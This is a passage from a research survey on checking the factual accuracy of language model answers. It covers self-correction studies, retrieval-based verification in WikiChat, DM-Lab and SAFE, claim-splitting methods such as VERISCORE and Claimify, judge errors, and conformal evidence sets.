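Later experiments support the idea behind the factored variant, but the benefits they measure are mostly small. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own output. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

and it averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message would, at that average, recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap.

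Those errors were planted, mainly in arithmetic and mathematics. Tsui also presented errors that models had actually made, including factual ones, as if they were the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Attributing an error to the user does little to help a model that finds the error convincing or lacks the knowledge to spot it.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, a 2026 study of eight open models, tested CoVe's check more directly, on problems in mathematics, science and common sense. The models caught 55% of wrong responses with an ordinary check of the full response, and 59% when they answered verification questions without seeing the response. They left the same share of correct responses alone with both methods.

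A weaker form of separation shows the model the draft but not the conversation that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts. Reviewing in a fresh session gave an F1 of 28.6%, which was not statistically significantly different from the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. Reviewing twice in the original session gave 21.7%.

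### Correcting facts from memory in newer models

Newer models can correct some factual errors without outside information, but the gains are modest. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Google's open model Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged its own answers and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always gave its most probable wording, so random sampling cannot explain the gain.

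However, Gemma approved 68% of its wrong answers, along with 98% of its correct ones. When it changed an answer, the new one was right only about 28% to 40% of the time. It was better at rejecting plausible wrong answers that it had not written.

Longer reasoning is no substitute for a source. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on factual questions without any tools. For most of them, more reasoning time did not consistently improve accuracy. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors on one test, but in 93.1% of the cases where it avoided an error, it did so by declining to answer. gpt-oss-20b first suggested "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and expressed more confidence in 2005, which was wrong. This resembles the problem with joint CoVe,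 where the model's first guess also stays in its context while it checks.

Zhao and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that training fixes what a model knows about patternless facts such as birthdays, and that further computation cannot add to it. They build on a point by Kalai and colleagues about such facts. This limits what self-checking can achieve, but a first draft may fall well short of that limit, as the 17% and 70% figures in the CoVe paper suggest.

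Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, make the stronger claim that without external information, revising an answer cannot reduce uncertainty about the right one. In their multiple-choice mathematics test, a second pass changed five models' accuracy very little, while people improved from 83% to 88% on average under the same conditions. Gemma's results on trivia count against the claim in its general form, as do the results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5's score there rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on logic puzzles, where a model can test a proposed solution against explicit rules.

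There are no such rules for checking a birthplace. Stav and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers to expert-level multiple-choice questions that require both knowledge and reasoning, 10.6% of all answers changed from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong.

Models do better at withholding doubtful answers than at repairing them. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to follow a CoVe-like routine. The model drafts an answer, answers a related question, answers the original again and declines to reply if its two answers conflict. The training leaves out the wrong answers in these examples so that the model doesn't learn the mistakes. On trivia questions, one version of this training cut Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 9.7%, while correct answers fell from 77.0% to 74.3%. A system could also keep a doubtful claim and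 hedge it according to the model's confidence (see the section on bullet points, tags and highlights).

### How much outside evidence adds

The right evidence can help a model far more than a second look. Saqlain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, had two small Gemini models judge 100 biomedical claims as supported, contradicted or lacking enough information, and varied only the models' access to evidence.

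| Evidence | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 59% |
| One search of the medical database PubMed, using the claim's own words | 53% | 49% |
| Searches that the model wrote itself | 62% | 62% |
| The correct abstracts | 86% | 79% |

The differences among the first three rows are not statistically significant. The last row somewhat overstates the value of evidence, because the correct labels describe what those particular abstracts show. A model that hasn't seen the abstracts has little basis for saying that they lack enough information.

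A stronger model had less to gain. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, a 2026 comparison of fact-checking methods, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 political and social media claims. The model judged 81.0% correctly with no evidence, 87.3% with evidence chosen by people, and only 38.1% with passages from a simple keyword search. The claims came from fact-checking websites, so the model may have seen some of the published verdicts in training. Even so, the drop of more than 40 points shows that poor evidence can badly mislead a model that would have done well from memory.

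### Nothing for the reader to look up

CoVe can delete or reword a claim, but it doesn't give a source for the claims it keeps. If it changed the Eiffel Tower's height from 350 to 330 metres, the reader would get a better number but no reference to the visitor guide that confirms it. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that showing the verification questions and answers would make the system's decisions easier to interpret. But those answers, such as "Michael Bloomberg was born in Boston", come from the same model, so a reader who doubts one still has to search for evidence.

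Asking the model to supply references from memory does not solve the problem. Without search, the two models Saqlain tested cited 335 PubMed record numbers. 327 of the records existed, but another language model judged only 3 relevant to the claim they were cited for. One citation for a claim about molecules that regulate inflammation led to an article on eyeglasses for children. When the models could search, about 67% of their citations were relevant.

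Dhuliawala and colleagues call adding retrieval an obvious extension of CoVe. The model would answer its verification questions from retrieved documents, which could also serve as citations.

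## WikiChat and later systems that build the answer from a list of checked claims

RARR and CoVe both repair the draft. A system can instead extract the draft's claims, check them, and write a new answer from a list of those that pass. *WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a Stanford chatbot that does this with Wikipedia as its source.

WikiChat does not patch the draft, for two reasons. RARR has to output a version of everything the model wrote, whereas a chatbot can leave out whatever it cannot confirm. A system that only checks a draft also cannot add events from after the model's training. WikiChat therefore fills its list from both a Wikipedia search and the model's draft. The draft is useful because a model can combine material that no single search would find. When a user asked for two books by William Faulkner and Toni Morrison with a common theme, GPT-3.5 suggested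 *The Sound and the Fury* and *Beloved* and compared their styles.

### The seven stages

Every stage is a prompt to a language model, and all but the third include worked examples. The illustrations below come from those prompts.

1. The model decides whether the user's message needs a search, writes a query, and notes whether the user wants recent results, a particular year or neither. The search returns three Wikipedia passages of up to 120 words.
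2. The model turns the relevant parts of each passage into bullet points and discards the rest. For the query "worst earthquake ever", one bullet point gives the magnitude and date of the 1934 Nepal–India earthquake.
3. Without seeing those passages, the model drafts a reply of at most one paragraph.
4. The model rewrites the draft's facts as self-contained bullet points, leaving out opinions. A draft that calls Elizabeth II the current monarch yields a claim that she is the monarch "as of" today's date, which a checker can test.
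5. A search finds two passages for each claim, and the model chooses one of three verdicts: the passages support the claim, refute it, or do not contain enough information. WikiChat keeps only supported claims.
6. The surviving claims join the bullet points from the second stage, and the model writes a reply from the combined list. It need not use every item.
7. The model scores this reply from 0 to 100 for relevance, naturalness, lack of repetition and correct treatment of time, then revises it. The instructions forbid new information.

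WikiChat differs most from RARR in its fifth stage. In one example, the claim is that the last eruption of the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa started on 25 March 1984. A retrieved article describes an eruption in November 2022, so the verdict is "refutes". WikiChat then drops the claim, whereas RARR would have tried to correct the date in the draft. The 2022 eruption can appear in WikiChat's reply only if the first search found it.

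WikiChat doesn't check the wording after the fifth stage. If the list is empty, the refining step receives the sentence "Sorry, I'm not sure" and adapts it to the conversation. When a user asked which ethical dilemmas the characters face in the film *M3GAN*, WikiChat said that it didn't want to spoil the plot, but that the film raises ethical questions about AI. Semnani and colleagues present this as an admission of ignorance, but a user would probably think WikiChat knew the answer.

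### A conversation about the Australian Open

The paper reproduces conversations about the men's singles at the 2023 Australian Open, which took place after GPT-4's training. Asked about the final, WikiChat replied that Novak Djokovic had beaten Stefanos Tsitsipas 6–3, 7–6, 7–6 for a tenth Australian Open title. It then listed the six players Tsitsipas had beaten to reach the final and gave a hamstring injury as the reason Carlos Alcaraz had missed the tournament.

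Without search, GPT-4 first described a match between "Player A and Player B". When the user supplied the names, it invented a score of 6–4, 6–2, 6–3. It later credited Djokovic with 11 Australian Open titles.

Semnani and colleagues found no factual errors in WikiChat's side of the conversation, but one answer did not fit the question. When the user asked for memorable moments from the final, WikiChat offered Djokovic's return to the top of the world rankings, which was a result of the win rather than a moment in the match. The fact had passed WikiChat's check, which did not cover whether it answered the question.

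### Scores from 2023

Semnani and colleagues wanted to test topics that ordinary volunteers know little about, so they had GPT-4 play the user. It received the title and first sentence of a Wikipedia article and held a conversation with each chatbot, which replied five times. They used 20 well-known topics (such as Albert Einstein), 20 obscure ones (such as the Finnish version of *Hell's Kitchen*) and 20 from early 2023.

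GPT-4 then split the replies into 5,974 claims. Three crowdworkers judged each claim against five Wikipedia passages, and the majority decided. The accuracy figures below are the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports.

| System | Well-known | Obscure | Recent | All | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 94.9 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 66.1 | 5.8 |
| WikiChat with GPT-4 | 98.8 | 94.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 26.6 |
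| WikiChat with GPT-3.5 | 97.1 | 82.2 | 88.2 | 89.2 | 14.4 |
| WikiChat with Llama 7B | 95.2 | 87.1 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 7.6 |
| Atlas | 90.6 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 88.8 | – |

The measure favours WikiChat because it checks claims against Wikipedia, which WikiChat had already used to filter its own. If GPT-4 makes a true statement that is missing from Wikipedia, it counts against GPT-4, whereas WikiChat would have dropped the statement. This cannot explain errors like the invented tennis score, but it may widen the gap between the two systems' scores on obscure topics.

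Atlas, an earlier system that retrieves before it writes, was almost as accurate as WikiChat with GPT-3.5, but its replies were much less informative. GPT-4 rated them 2.8 out of 5 on this measure, compared with 4.6 for WikiChat.

On average, the GPT-4 version of WikiChat extracted 2.4 claims from each draft, and 62% passed the check. The pass rate was 80% on well-known topics, 55% on obscure ones and 44% on recent ones, so drafts contributed least on topics the model knew little about. About 27% of the claims in the final replies came from drafts and the rest from the first search.

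With the check, an answer cost about 70 cents (19.6 cents per claim, with 3.6 claims per reply), compared with roughly 2 cents for GPT-4 alone. In their Stanford lecture *Minimizing Hallucination in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lam and Semnani put the number of model calls per reply at 5 + *n* + *c*, where *n* is the number of retrieved documents and *c* the number of claims in the draft. Three documents and two or three claims therefore require about ten calls. To save time, Semnani and colleagues trained the small open model Llama 7B to imitate the GPT-4 pipeline.

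They also recruited 40 people to chat with either WikiChat or GPT-4 about a recent topic of their choice. WikiChat's accuracy was 97.9% and GPT-4's was 42.9%, yet their average ratings were close, at 3.8 and 3.4 out of 5. Some people praised GPT-4 after conversations full of false statements. Six complained that WikiChat had not answered them directly when Wikipedia lacked the information.

### Changes since 2023

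These results are for an early version of GPT-4 that could not search. Lam and Semnani note that by 2024 ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity all offered retrieval. The 31-point gap is therefore weak evidence of what WikiChat would add to a current chatbot.

According to release notes on SourceForge (2024), WikiChat 2.0 could search tables and information boxes in ten languages, and designers could adapt it to their own documents. It also offered an option to draft an answer and extract its claims in one step, to save time and money. Version 2.1 made the combined step standard and added citations to the replies, according to its release notes on SourceForge (2025).

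A 2026 system also starts from an answer and filters its claims, but with a numerical score in place of a verdict. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline that splits the answer into atomic claims and gives each claim *c* the score

*R*(*c*) = the highest value of sim(*x*, *d*) × sim(*c*, *d*) over all retrieved documents *d*, or 0 if that value is negative

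where *x* is the question and sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The system keeps claims that score above a threshold, which its designers set using examples that a language model has labelled as supported or not. After that, filtering a new answer needs no judge. But a page that gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 330 metres is very similar to the claim that the tower is 350 metres tall, so the false claim could score almost as high as the true one.

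### Why a machine checker benefits from the list

A program can handle each claim in a list separately. In another lecture, *Knowledge Assistants Grounded on Free Text*, Lam and Semnani simplify fact-checking by assuming that the checker compares claims against one agreed source and that an atomic claim is either true or false, so each claim needs only one verdict. The checker can also process the claims in parallel, and a failure affects only one claim. These advantages depend on splitting the text correctly (see the section on SAFE).

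*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes attaching two small sets of passages to every claim, one for and one against, along with a decision to support, refute or abstain.

WikiChat loses these links when it turns the list into prose. The model can combine items, so no record shows which words came from which item. To measure accuracy, Semnani and colleagues had to split the finished replies into claims again. A system can preserve the links by forbidding the model to combine items.

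### One claim per sentence in the DM-Lab system

*DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Yale that enforces such a rule. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, organised by the US standards agency NIST. Its 2026 RAG track gave participants 119 requests for information, averaging 83 words, and a collection of 553 million documents. Answers could have up to 1,024 words, with up to three citations per sentence.

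DM-Lab takes its claims from retrieved evidence, and the model never drafts an answer from memory, so it is not a draft-first pipeline. Like WikiChat, it makes an intermediate list of claims, but about a quarter of WikiChat's claims came from a draft.

The system splits the 40 highest-ranked documents into sentences and keeps up to 80, each with an identifier. GPT-5.6 Sol extracts claims of at most 22 words, and every claim must cite at least one identifier. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, rereads the evidence for facts the first pass missed. After removing near-duplicates, the system turns each claim into one sentence of 12 to 28 words. The prompt includes the rule "Do not merge claims", and a sentence may cite only the sources of its own claim.

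GPT-4.1 mini then compares each sentence with up to 4,000 characters of each document it cites. It labels each citation as full support, partial support or no support, and the system removes those with no support. In development tests, this raised citation precision from 72.5% to 92.6%, while recall stayed at 73.1%.

Removing a bad citation can raise precision without raising recall. Suppose an answer has two sentences with one citation each, and only the first citation supports its sentence. Precision and recall are both 1/2. Removing the second citation raises precision to 1, but recall remains 1/2 because the second sentence still lacks support.

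The system deletes the citation but keeps the sentence. In the submitted answers, 1,948 of 8,003 sentences (24.3%) were left without a source. WikiChat's rule would have removed them. Some may have been correct, since the supporting passage could have been outside the 4,000 characters the checker received. Irankhah and colleagues suggest rewriting such sentences to fit their sources.

Many important facts were also lost between the search and the answer. On the development topics, the retrieved documents contained 98.4% of the facts that assessors considered vital, and the selected evidence sentences contained 71.0%. The finished answers contained 54.9% by a word-matching measure and 36.3% under a stricter test of support. A version that used the assessors' list of facts reached only 48.1% on the stricter test.

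In the official evaluation, human assessors found 46.1% of the vital facts in the answers to one batch of 25 requests, but the figure was 7.7% in the automatic assessment. The difference is too large to treat the two methods as interchangeable, and Irankhah and colleagues do not explain it.

### What gets lost between the claims

The average DM-Lab answer has 67 sentences, in the order the system selected them. Irankhah and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce a list of facts with weak transitions and little synthesis. They propose grouping claims by the part of the request they answer, which would improve the order but would not connect the facts to each other.

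A splitter could turn the statement that the Eiffel Tower escaped demolition because it was useful as a radio antenna into two claims, that the city had planned to take the tower down and that the tower served as an antenna. Both could pass without any check that the antenna was the reason the tower survived. If the model then writes each claim as its own sentence, the explanation is lost, but if it can join them, as in WikiChat, it may restore the causal link or invent a different one. The splitter can make the link a third claim, but a passage must then state it for the claim to pass.

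Reasoning is harder still to preserve. RARR corrected Homer Simpson's number of fingers but didn't change the conclusion that depended on it, about whether he can count to five on one hand. In a claim list, that conclusion would need its own evidence, which few encyclopedia articles would provide. A strict filter would probably delete the conclusion whether or not it followed from the facts. Claim lists therefore suit questions that call for separate facts better than questions that call for an argument. The section on bullet points, tags and highlights covers whether bullet points help human readers.

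### When the source lacks sources

When WikiChat marks a claim "supported", it means that the claim agrees with Wikipedia. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, examined the support for Wikipedia's own claims. They split 1,485 biographies into claims and had GPT-4o mini judge how well each was supported. In a pilot, the model agreed only moderately with human annotators, about as well as they agreed with one another.

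The bodies of the articles did not support 19.3% of the claims in the introductions. These unsupported claims were often dates and places of birth or death. The cited sources did not support 26.5% of the claims in the body, counting only sentences that cite a source anyone can open online. Readers could not trace 82% of the claims in the introductions to an outside source, because the supporting sentences in the body had no citations.

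These claims may still be true. The evidence may be in a book or behind a paywall, and editors often put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover everything in it. Walden and colleagues also studied only biographies. But a reader who traces a WikiChat claim to Wikipedia will often be unable to check it against Wikipedia's own sources.

Relying on a fixed collection can also exclude true claims. Walden and colleagues tested ColBERTv2, the search model in the original WikiChat, on finding the sentences in an article that support a claim in its introduction. Its ranking score was 88 out of 100 when one sentence held all the evidence and 34 when the evidence was spread over three. WikiChat searched for short passages instead of single sentences, but it retrieved only two per claim, so it could easily miss scattered evidence and drop the claim.

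A larger collection can contain many duplicates. Irankhah and colleagues cite an estimate that 39.6% of the documents in the TREC collection have a duplicate. DM-Lab filters out near-duplicates before ranking. Without that step, all three citations on a sentence could lead to copies of the same text.

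## SAFE, which splits an answer into facts and grades each by search

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang et al., 2024) introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a Google DeepMind system that grades long answers. Most of SAFE consists of two components that WikiChat and DM-Lab also rely on, a splitter that turns text into claims and a judge that compares each claim with evidence. SAFE does not edit answers, but a draft-first pipeline could use its verdicts to decide what to cite, correct or flag.

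SAFE's forerunner is FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which was used to score CoVe's biographies. FActScore compares every fact with one Wikipedia article chosen in advance, so it can check "His notable film credits include *The Game*" without being told who "his" refers to. SAFE searches the web, so the fact itself has to identify the person.

### From answer to score

SAFE uses a language model for each of its five steps:

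1. **Split.** The model lists the individual facts in each sentence, using FActScore's prompt with a short task description added.
2. **Make self-contained.** It replaces vague references, such as pronouns, with names.
3. **Test relevance.** It drops facts that do not help to answer the question. In Wei and colleagues' example, an answer about the Eiffel Tower includes the fact that the Nile is in Egypt.
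4. **Search.** It writes a Google query, reads the top three results and refines the query, for five queries in all.
5. **Give a verdict.** It labels the fact supported or not supported. "Not supported" covers both contradicted facts and facts for which the search found no evidence.

The score combines accuracy and detail. If *S* is the number of supported facts and *N* the number of relevant facts without support, then

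precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

recall = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if *S* = 0

*K* is the number of supported facts that the user wants. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains why the formula needs such a number: in most cases nobody can list every fact that an ideal long answer should contain. Facts beyond the *K*th do not raise recall. Here are three invented answers with *K* = 24:

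| Answer | Supported | Not supported | Precision | Recall | F1@24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Long | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The long answer scores higher even though it has five times as many unsupported facts as the medium one. With *K* = 12, the medium answer would score higher, by 0.95 to 0.86. *VERISCORE*, which adopts the formula, sets *K* to the median number of facts in the tested models' answers, which ranges from 11 for everyday chatbot requests to 32 for a set of fact-seeking questions. The paper acknowledges that the score favours longer answers and that longer is not always better.

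### Agreement with human raters, and cost

Wei and colleagues tested SAFE on about 16,000 biographical facts that human raters had already labelled for FActScore. SAFE agreed with the raters on 72% of them. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements themselves, with full access to the web, and found SAFE right in 76 cases and the raters right in 19. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human raters.

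The raters used Wikipedia, while SAFE and the reviewers could search the whole web, so some of the disagreements probably came from different evidence rather than careless rating. SAFE may also have made many errors. If it was wrong in 24% of the disagreements, it was wrong on about 7% of all the facts, plus any where it made the same mistake as the raters.

*VERISCORE* adds that Wei and colleagues validated SAFE only on biographies, although they applied it to 38 topics. SAFE's cost also depends on the model. With GPT-4, the fixed text in the rewording and relevance prompts alone cost about $1.70 per 100 claims.

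### How splitting one sentence can go wrong

Suppose an answer about the actor and martial artist Chuck Norris contains this sentence, adapted from an example in *VERISCORE*:

> His victory there in 1968 solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world.

A careless splitter might produce "He won there in 1968" and "He is one of the best martial artists in the world". A search can't verify the first claim because it has lost the context that identifies who won and where, and no search can settle the second because it is an opinion.

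A better splitter would name Norris and the karate championship, and state only that he has a reputation as a leading martial artist. Both claims could then pass, but neither covers whether the championship "solidified" that reputation. If Norris owed his reputation to his films, both claims would be true but the original sentence would still mislead. Keeping the sentence whole preserves the link, but a source must then confirm all of it at once. *VERISCORE* found that such long claims often end up without a clear verdict.

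*VERISCORE* also compares its splitter with SAFE's on 120 texts of many kinds. Three annotators were asked to choose the list of claims with the most checkable and least uncheckable content, and they chose SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. That criterion matches what *VERISCORE*'s splitter was designed for, but SAFE's output also had clear faults. It included the claim "3.2 is a number", and it split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. Overlaps distort the score because one statement is counted several times.

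In a smaller test on five texts, SAFE's relevance step removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One of them gave the construction dates of an Italian castle in an answer to a question about beautiful castles.

### Claimify and missing context

Claimify, the Microsoft method that drops sentences with nothing to check, also looks for ambiguity before it splits a sentence into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* gives the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that both companies made progress in both fields, or that each made progress in one.

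Claimify uses a language model to judge whether readers who know the question and the surrounding text would probably agree on what a sentence means. If not, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing, even from any clear parts. Otherwise it writes out the claims and puts inferred context in brackets so readers can see which words the model added, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

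The Claimify paper compared methods for splitting answers into claims, running each with GPT-4o on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. To test for missing context, it had the model write the fullest possible version of each claim, then searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. For example, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" may fail the check if Smith opposes regulation of health care, even though the original sentence was about his remarks on electric vehicles.

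| Measure (%) | SAFE | *VERISCORE* | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that follow from the original text | 96.6 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Sentences with facts from which it extracts a claim | 99.5 | 67.8 | 93.9 |
| Sentences without facts that it leaves out | 6.5 | 97.9 | 88.3 |
| Claims whose verdict changes when context returns | 12.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |

SAFE extracts claims from almost everything, and *VERISCORE* misses nearly a third of the sentences that contain facts. Claimify balances these two problems best, but about one in nine of its verdicts still changes when the missing context is restored to the claim. Of SAFE's claims, 7.0% passed only without the context and 5.5% passed only with it. Some verdicts may change because the two versions of a claim can bring up different pages in search.

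For another 9.2% of SAFE's claims and 7.9% of Claimify's, both the shorter and the fuller version passed, but the evidence for the shorter one did not support the fuller one. In an example from the paper, a sentence describes someone named Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and the claim becomes "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could confirm this with a page about a building designer named John Miller. A draft-first pipeline would then reach the right verdict but cite a page about the wrong man.

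### Whether splitting improves the verdicts

Recent models seldom distort a text when they split it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims by hand and found one that misrepresented the answer and 13 that made no sense without their context. *VetScore* (2026), on veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages, most of which were minor and had little effect on the final score.

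Faithful splitting does not guarantee better verdicts. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that earlier studies found the benefit varies with the length of the text and the strength of the judge. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a case in which splitting helped. A claim about Alzheimer's disease combined three statements, one of which got the direction of an effect wrong. Strong evidence for the other two hid the error, and judging the wrong statement separately produced the correct verdict.

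*CREDENCE* combines the verdicts on the pieces by majority, so a claim with two true pieces and one false one can pass. The fact-checking systems in *DecMetrics* (2025) accept a claim only if every piece has support, and splitting slightly lowered their performance. One reason is that errors accumulate. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of true pieces, and its errors are independent, a true sentence with four pieces has a 34% chance of failing (1 − 0.9⁴).

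Splitting can also help a system find sources for an answer it has already written. Balasubramaniam, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models*, give the example of a question asking whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The answer "Yes, both were American" needs one source for each man. On questions of this type, telling GPT-4.1 mini to split the answer before citing raised its citation F1 from 0.61 to 0.75. Splitting also helped on two other datasets, but on questions about scientific papers the score fell slightly, from 0.49 to 0.48.

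### When the judge is wrong

Even people often cannot reach a clear verdict from search results. Annotators for *VERISCORE* checked 320 claims against the titles and short extracts that Google returned. They found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. When the designers read the full web pages for 15 of the inconclusive claims, they could confirm only one more. Most "not supported" verdicts in such a system therefore mean that the search was inconclusive, so flagging these claims as false would be misleading.

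*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) shows how much an automatic judge can distort a result. It compared two systems that answered questions about 24 research papers. One retrieved passages from the papers, and the other browsed a wiki that a model had written from them. GPT-5.4 judged whether each cited claim followed from its source. At first it found support for 18.9% of the retrieval system's claims and 40.2% of the wiki system's.

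The cause was a programming error that cut every source to its first 1,500 characters. This shortened the evidence for 128 of the retrieval system's 132 claims and for none of the wiki's. With the full text, the ranking reversed, with retrieval at 53.8% and the wiki at 41.5%.

Cochran discovered the error by having two people label 100 of the claims. They agreed with each other on 94, while the corrected judge's labels matched one person's on 69 and the other's on 65. In every remaining disagreement, the person accepted the claim and GPT-5.4 rated it only partially supported or, in a few cases, contradicted. GPT-5.4 did not give full support to about 40% of the claims that people accepted. By the human labels, the two systems did about equally well.

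### The arithmetic of flags

An error rate that sounds low can still produce mostly wrong flags. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, 2 of them false, and the checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. On average it produces

2 × 0.8 = 1.6 correct flags

18 × 0.1 = 1.8 wrong flags

More than half of the flags are wrong because true claims outnumber false ones nine to one. The flags are still informative, because a flagged claim has a 47% chance of being false and an unflagged one about 2.4%, compared with 10% before the check.

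If catching one false claim is independent of catching the other, the chance of catching both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, and it would be above 64% if the same gap in the search tended to hide both errors. For a longer answer with ten false claims, the chance of catching all of them, assuming independence, falls to 11%, so an answer with no remaining flags is not necessarily free of errors.

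Every row of the table uses 20 claims, but the other assumptions vary. The last row uses rates close to those of Cochran's corrected judge, which accepted no claim that the annotators had rejected. That row also assumes that partial support, too, triggers a flag.

| False claims | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
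| 2 | 80% | 10% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 47% |
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 0.8 | 1.9 | 30% |
| 2 | 80% | 2% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 82% |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 2.0 | 7.2 | 22% |

As models make fewer errors, a larger share of the flags from a checker of the same quality will be wrong. Reducing false alarms improves the flags far more than catching the last few errors does. A pipeline that deletes flagged claims would remove more true claims than false ones in three of these four cases. If it shows the flags instead, the outcome depends on how readers respond (see the section on experiments on people checking claims with AI help).

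### Conformal evidence sets

A checker could also abstain when the evidence is unclear. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a method that allows this. The method gives the reader two sets of passages for each claim, one supporting and one contradicting, with a stated error rate for the sets. That rate does not cover the verdict or the decision to abstain.

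The method, CES, starts with a model that estimates the probability that a passage supports a claim. Its designers then use labelled examples to decide how high this probability must be for a passage to enter the supporting set:

1. For each example claim, take the true supporting passage with the highest probability *p*, and record the score 1 − *p*.
2. Sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest.
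3. Choose an error rate α and use the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit.

With 19 examples and α = 10%, the limit is the 18th score. If that score is 0.6, every passage with a support probability of at least 0.4 enters the set. CES sets the limit for contradicting passages in the same way.

For a new claim, the supporting set then has at least a 90% chance of containing a passage that truly supports it. This holds only if the search found such a passage and the new claims are similar enough to the examples that a random shuffle could have swapped them.

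CES bases its verdict on the two sets of passages and abstains if both are empty. If only one set has passages, it chooses that side. If both do, it picks the side with the highest single probability and abstains on a tie. In one example, the claim is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627, so CES shows one passage on each side.

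On 2,000 test claims similar to the examples, with a target of 90%, the supporting set contained a valid passage 92.1% of the time and the contradicting set 92.9%. On FEVER, the older Wikipedia dataset that EFEC's designers used, these figures fell to 83.3% and 81.5%, even when the examples came from FEVER itself. The designers attribute part of the shortfall to differences between groups of Wikipedia pages. Verdicts on FEVER were correct 80.2% of the time, about the same as with a simpler method that used only the strongest passage.

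In a small test of a complete pipeline, a model answered 60 questions and split its answers into 194 claims, many of them remarks about missing context. CES should have abstained on the 142 claims for which the search found no evidence either way, but it did not abstain on any of them. The limit for supporting passages partly explains this. It was set using a dataset in which every claim has evidence, and it admitted any passage with a support probability of about 8% or more, so weak passages could easily fill a set. CES can give a reviewer evidence on both sides of a dispute, but this version cannot reliably recognise when there is no evidence.

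### Training a model on checked claims

Verdicts can also guide a model's training, before it writes any drafts. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to answer by imitating example responses. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stick to What You Know* that if the examples contain facts the model never properly learned, it learns to guess. They test two ways of building safer examples.

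**Evidence Rewrite** resembles WikiChat. The untrained model drafts an answer, and a pipeline uses *VERISCORE*'s splitter to break it into claims, then checks them against Wikipedia. Another model then writes a new answer from the supported claims, or a refusal if too little remains.

**Recall Rewrite** checks what the model knows without using outside evidence. It splits a human-written response into factual claims and generates five questions about each. The untrained model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that confirms it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. Another model then removes the unknown claims from the response.

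Becker and colleagues applied both methods to 3,468 conversations and used the results to train Qwen 3 4B, a small open model. They then asked it for 500 biographies:

| Training examples | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 3,663 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |

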